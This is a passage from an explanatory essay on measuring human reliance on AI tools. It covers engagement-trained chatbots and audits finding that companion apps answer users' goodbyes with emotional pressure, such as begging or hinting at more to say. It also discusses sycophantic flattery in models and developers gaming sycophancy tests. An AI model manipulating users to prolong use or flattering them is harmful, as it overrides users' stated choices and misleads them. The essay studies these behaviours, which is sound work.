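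The training data needed no human judges. In one version, the researchers labelled the last two replies of every conversation as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging. This method is quick and cheap, but it counts every ending as a failure. If a chatbot calms an anxious user, who then says thank you and goes to sleep, the reply that helped gets the same label as one that bored a user into leaving.

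The researchers also tried predicting whether users would press a button to ask for a different reply, which usually means that they disliked the first one. They compared the versions over 30 days on separate groups of new users, with a fourth group using the chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
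| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of every 1,000 new users would still have been active on day 30 without a reward model, the first version would have kept 112 and the second 125, even though the second hardly lengthened conversations. A company choosing between the two by conversation length would have picked the one that kept fewer users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real.

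*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* found a similar conflict in conversations with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 2024 study reports that people who had very long conversations with Zo came back less often, and that those who came back most had shorter ones. The data are correlational, so long conversations may not have driven anyone away.

Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (an increase of 1.2%, ±2.5 points), but training it to predict ratings of at least three stars increased length by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding ones that users loved.

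Irvine and colleagues assumed that people keep talking because they enjoy it. They did not measure how users felt or whether the app was good for them. Other research has found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, so some of the extra retention may reflect a real benefit.

### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people who stay longer on companion apps don't always enjoy it. To study how the apps respond to a goodbye, they had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said it was time to go, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

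| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, had none, so a companion app can do without such replies. But the audit doesn't show why the others had them. A company may have designed them or trained its model on engagement, but the model may also have learned clingy dialogue from fiction, and some of these apps offer characters written by users. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, although its researchers had described selecting replies for engagement, so training for longer conversations doesn't necessarily produce a high rate.

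The researchers then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five kinds of emotional pressure. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
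|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral reply did, but enjoyment didn't explain why. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to write more in response to all five, often to complain. Many others kept writing out of politeness. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

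A third experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed the result for the hint. After a 15-minute chat, people who received the hint rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, against 52 for those who got a neutral reply, but the two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally (57 and 58). This resembles the second phase of a visit in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people stay after they have stopped benefiting.

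Users would probably leave over the crudest tactics, so a company that tracked retention might well drop them. The hint that the companion has more to say is harder to catch, because it kept people longest without making them any more likely to say they would quit. Both session length and retention could therefore favour it. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured intentions to quit, not actual quitting, and only after a single exchange. People may tire of a companion that always has one more thing to say.

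The hint also adds little to total use. In the researchers' data from Flourish, 11.5% of conversations included a farewell. If an app with that rate answered every farewell with a hint that kept people for 82 more seconds, its average conversation would grow by only about nine seconds. The tactic matters mainly because it overrides a choice the user has just stated. It isn't overreliance, because someone who stays another minute hasn't accepted anything false.

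### Verdicts on addictive design

In 2026, courts began to hold platforms liable for designs that keep people engaged. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after another verdict against the industry in New Mexico. The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the verdict was for $6 million.

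Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of social media addiction on which the verdicts rest. It also argues that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects to get around Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one person, so its verdict is weak evidence about how engagement ranking affects users in general. The objection about editorial decisions is less persuasive for a companion chatbot, because the company's own model writes the messages.

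### Where work assistants differ

Feeds and work assistants have the same weakness when companies optimise them for users' behaviour, because that behaviour doesn't always show whether the product helped. Facebook counted comments whether or not readers were glad to have seen the post, much as Cursor's simplified reward counted presses of the tab key regardless of the code's quality.

A social feed can only choose among existing posts, although publishers may learn over months to write more of the kind it promotes, such as angry ones. An assistant writes a new answer every time, so training can change what it produces for everyone at once.

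Chai's method falls between the two. Suppose 1 in 100 replies its chatbot writes contains a manipulative hook. The chance that at least one of four candidate replies has a hook is 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴), so picking the most engaging of the four can raise the rate from 1% to at most 3.9%. If Chai instead trained the chatbot itself on the same reward, as the researchers were considering, this limit would not apply.

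The customer is also different. Facebook earns nearly all of its revenue from advertisers, who pay for users' attention, while an employer pays for both the assistant and the time its staff spend with it. If a hook held an employee for an extra 80 seconds at the end of each of 20 conversations a day, the employer would lose almost 27 minutes of work and have good reason to complain or switch products. A supplier that charges by the token may still earn more from longer sessions, but its customers can see the charges on their bills.

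An employer's wish to save time protects much less against overreliance on an AI assistant than against overuse of a social feed, because workers finish sooner when they accept the assistant's work without reading it. An employer that rewards speed could therefore encourage careless checking.

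## Measures that separate useful reliance from overreliance

In the opening example, team B had a higher acceptance rate than team A but let through three times as many mistakes. Their manager could discover this by planting errors among the tool's suggestions and counting how many each team accepts.

This estimates e, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. A team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the manager also needs to know a, the share of right suggestions it accepts. The difference between them measures how well the team tells the two apart:

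gap = a − e

| Team | Acceptance rate | Right ones accepted (a) | Wrong ones accepted (e) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| B | 94% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

Team B ranks first by acceptance rate, but team A ranks first by the gap. Accepting everything, accepting nothing and choosing at random all give an average gap of zero, so a team can't raise it just by accepting more or fewer suggestions.

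The gap doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. Suppose team C accepts 65% of right suggestions and 5% of wrong ones, which is also a gap of 60 points. If the tool is right 80% of the time, team C accepts 52 right suggestions and 1 wrong one per 100 shown, compared with 72 and 6 for team A. Team C therefore misses 20 more right suggestions to avoid 5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

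### Planting errors at work

Many airports already use seeded errors every day. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some of the projected images look unrealistic, so screeners might learn to recognise the fakes instead of the threats.

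A company could likewise plant mistakes in an AI assistant's output, but it would have to track each one and remove it before it reached a customer. The planted mistakes would also need to resemble the tool's real ones. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers altered 34 of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had to discard eight because the error was debatable or experts couldn't verify it from the video. Twelve experts flagged 44% of the remaining errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A company that plants mistakes more obvious than the tool's real ones will therefore overestimate how often users catch the real ones.

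People can miss an AI's error without following it. The experts had rated the videos before they saw the AI's ratings, and they seldom changed their minds. Across 312 chances to be misled, they moved their own rating towards the planted error only about 11 times.

People supervising a coding agent have no such answer of their own. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a survey would not have revealed the problem. The share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the result again depends heavily on the choice of errors.

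Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who have just caught a planted mistake may be unusually careful for a short while. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 577 people, in which errors were induced in 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI tool's diagrams. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Frequent seeding could therefore make staff rely too little on a tool that is more accurate than the planted errors make it seem.

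Planting fewer errors avoids this but takes longer. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 90 planted errors per team to reliably distinguish a team that accepts 30% of them from one that accepts 50%. If a team's ten employees each see 100 suggestions a day and one in 100 is planted, reaching 90 takes nine working days. Employees could warn each other about the planted errors, so the company would have to keep writing new ones.

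### Whether the advice changed the answer

When someone accepts a wrong suggestion, they may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. To exclude such cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer each question before they see the AI's advice, and again afterwards. They then calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

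relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a clerk answers 100 yes-no questions, then sees the AI's answers and can change their own. The two agree on 70 questions. In 20 of the other 30, the AI is right, and the clerk switches in 12 of them, so relative AI reliance is 60%. In the remaining 10, the clerk is right and keeps the answer in 7, so relative self-reliance is 70%. The advice corrected 12 answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. The clerk's final answers match the AI's 85% of the time, but 70 of those 85 answers already matched before the clerk saw the AI's.

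The two ratios need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues tested them on people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The second figure means that people switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. They seem to have mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong, though the researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched 38.9% of the time when it was right and 30.6% when it was wrong, which is better, but the gap is still small.

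A design that improves one ratio can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to accept right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. A single combined score can hide this. In the used-car experiment described earlier, Mishra and colleagues found that adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that they got better at catching mistakes.

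Asking for a first answer roughly doubles the number of decisions people have to make, which uses up much of the time the tool is supposed to save. Someone in a hurry can also enter anything as a first answer and decide after seeing the advice, in which case the ratios measure little more than how often that person accepts the AI's suggestions. The method suits questions with a few possible answers, but it is impractical for tasks like drafting a report, because people would have to write the whole report before asking the assistant for a draft. According to Raees and Papangelis, there is still little research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

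### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

People can lose accuracy by following an AI too often, or by following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues separate these losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right in each kind of case and chooses the answer more likely to be right.

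Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-no questions. The AI is right in 90% of the 60 routine cases but only 30% of the 40 unusual ones. The person follows the AI 70 times:

| Decision-maker | Follows the AI in routine cases | Follows the AI in unusual cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 | 0 | 82 |
| Ideal, but forced to follow the AI 70 times | 60 | 10 | 78 |
| The actual person | 45 | 25 | 60 |
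| Someone who always follows the AI | 60 | 40 | 66 |

The person gets 22 fewer answers right than the ideal (82 − 60). Following the AI too often accounts for only 4 of these (82 − 78), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 18 (78 − 60), which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide each loss by 16, the number of answers the ideal gains over always following the AI.

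This person needs help recognising unusual cases. A manager who noticed only that they followed the AI 70 times instead of 60 might tell them to trust it less, but if the person cut back to 60 and kept the same mix of cases, they would get only about 56 answers right.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used law school admission test questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people overrely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from also using their answers.

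That finding also affects how to read Schemmer and colleagues' results, because they used the same kind of task. Their AI was right 86% of the time in general and people about 55%, but the researchers chose the test questions so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. In real use, people would have done much better by nearly always following the advice. A test with so much wrong advice is good for measuring whether people can spot errors, but it can make healthy reliance look dangerous.

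This method requires first answers, correct answers and enough similar cases to estimate who is usually right. If every case is a different piece of text, there may not be enough similar cases, and the calculation can overstate how well an ideal decision-maker could do. The method is therefore more useful to researchers than to a manager who wants a weekly figure.

### Working without the tool

Someone may use an assistant well today but become less able to check its work, as researchers feared with the Polish endoscopists. To measure this, an employer or researcher has to test the person without the tool. Comparing schoolwork done with AI to exams taken without it isn't enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on the exams, but the two also differed in format, stakes and timing.

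Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, solved this problem by giving everyone the same quiz. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took the quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

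In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

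Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
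| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the first and last rows both took their code from the assistant, so an acceptance rate would hardly distinguish them, but their quiz scores were 47 points apart. The groups are tiny. People also chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. A new experiment could assign people to each approach at random.

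The quiz tested understanding minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what people remembered a month later or whether they accepted wrong code. A company might reasonably accept some loss of understanding for a tool its staff will always have, as long as someone can still recognise when the tool is wrong.

Such tests are expensive and easy to cheat on. Each participant received $150 for a session of up to 75 minutes, for a total of $7,800. In an early trial on another recruitment platform, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second trial there, about 25% did, even after more explicit warnings. The researchers then switched platforms and used screen recordings to confirm that people followed the rule. An employer that tests staff remotely should expect the same problem, especially if the results affect their pay.

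### Results weeks later

The most relevant measure is often the eventual outcome, such as whether a program failed or a patient recovered. The amount of accepted code that remains in use is an easy approximation, but it includes code with unnoticed mistakes. Counting failures avoids that problem if the company waits long enough for them to appear.

Failures are often rare, however, so detecting a difference takes a lot of data. If 4% of one team's software changes cause a serious fault and 3% of another's do, a company would need about 5,300 changes from each team to detect the difference reliably, compared with 90 seeded errors in the earlier example. Penda's trial of AI advice in Kenya followed 9,691 patients and still couldn't establish whether the tool reduced treatment failures. The tool may also change several times while the data is being collected, in which case the result applies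 to a version no longer in use.

Teams can also lower their failure rate by taking easier work or by checking less carefully for faults. A company can prevent some of this by giving both teams similar work and having outsiders check for faults.

### Measuring reliance in ordinary work

Asking people how much they rely on AI is much easier. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more, but the correlation was only 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Satisfaction is an even less direct guide. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, although about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34.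 Some developers valued it for other reasons, such as having to ask colleagues for help less often.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead record what people do on screen. Software divides the recording into steps, and a language model estimates how many steps an average user would have needed without AI:

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) / steps without AI

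If a job takes six steps with AI and would have taken ten without it, the score is 0.4. The researchers tested the measure on 40 freelance developers who had either one hour or four to build a small web application, expecting those with less time to rely more on AI. The average score was 0.45 in the short sessions and 0.31 in the long ones. Developers also kept a larger share of the AI-written code in the short sessions, 15% compared with 5%, but with so few participants that difference could have been due to chance.

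A high score alone doesn't indicate overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their finished program worked. Those with higher scores generally understood their programs less well, but one group scored fairly high on both measures. They had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the job.

The method requires continuous records of keystrokes and screenshots, which many employees would reasonably refuse to share with their employer. They could also lower their score by adding pointless steps. Five extra steps in the example would bring the score to (15 − 11) / 15, or 0.27, without changing how much the AI did.

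Reliance is harder to measure in writing because people can borrow an idea without copying the words. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people do two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared each text with the suggestion in several ways, including the share of distinct words the two had in common. The average overlap was 10.8% for people who had seen the suggestion and 9.3% for people who hadn't. Most of the overlap evidently came from writing about the same story, so a similarity score means little without a comparison group.

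Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that displays these similarities as bars while a person writes, and tested it with four students. One tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". Another concluded from the bars that they could rely on the AI more. The display can make writers aware of what they are borrowing, but a student who wants a low score can reword the AI's sentences and keep all of its arguments.

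The researchers say they measured how much AI text people adopted, not overreliance. All the AI suggestions in the study were accurate, so using them may have improved the writing. Whether borrowing is a problem depends on the purpose of the writing. A teacher who sets an essay so that students practise reasoning has reason to worry even if the borrowed argument is good.

### Testing the model before release

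An AI lab can test a model for sycophancy before release, when it can't yet observe how users will respond. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to run such tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance, an unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, to its standard safety tests for new models.

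A lab needs separate tests for factual questions, personal advice and long emotional conversations, because a model that holds firm on facts may still flatter people about their behaviour. In recent tests, Grok 4.6 gave up a correct answer under pressure only 0.04% of the time. But the 11 models tested on personal advice often flattered the people they advised.

A model could also score perfectly on Grok's test by never changing its answer, which would make it useless when the user is right. The test should therefore include both right and wrong objections, just as a test of users should include both right and wrong suggestions. If a model drops its answer after 80% of right objections and 5% of wrong ones, the 75-point gap is more informative than the 5% alone.

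Developers can game these tests, even unintentionally, by training a model on similar questions until it does well on the tests but not elsewhere. A lab can reduce the risk by having outsiders write new tests and by deciding in advance what score would stop a launch. Without a preset score, a manager who sees a mediocre sycophancy score and excellent user ratings can decide that the sycophancy score is good enough.

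Such tests measure the model's answers, not what people do with them. Labs could also seed the same number of errors in an old and a new model's answers and compare how many volunteers accept from each. If volunteers accept more errors from the new model, its errors are more convincing, even if its sycophancy score hasn't changed.

### When an adoption metric is enough

These measures are slower, more intrusive and less realistic than counting clicks. Volunteers know they are in a study, and researchers often use short tasks and include far more errors than a good tool would make. A company that ran all of these tests continuously would probably spend more on measurement than it saved with the tool.

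Adoption metrics are good enough for some decisions. A company that wants to cancel unused licences only needs to know who uses the tool. A very low acceptance rate is a good reason to ask staff what is wrong with the tool. Acceptance rates can also help a developer compare small changes to the same model, as GitHub's researchers suggested, if the length and timing of suggestions stay the same.

Whether reliance is useful also depends on how accurate the tool is and how much harm its mistakes do. If 99% of suggestions are right, even someone who accepts them all will accept only one wrong suggestion in every 100. That is harmless on a phone keyboard, because the writer will usually see the wrong word and can fix it in a second. For a system that suggests drug doses, the same error rate could mean 100 wrong doses in every 10,000 suggestions, so a hospital would need to know how many its staff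 catch.

A software company could track daily how often staff accept the assistant's suggestions. It could also test staff with planted mistakes twice a year, and whenever it changes the tool or starts rewarding people for using it. If the overall acceptance rate rises and the share of planted mistakes accepted stays the same, the tool has probably become more useful. If both rates rise, the company should look at how staff check suggestions before treating the higher acceptance rate as a success.
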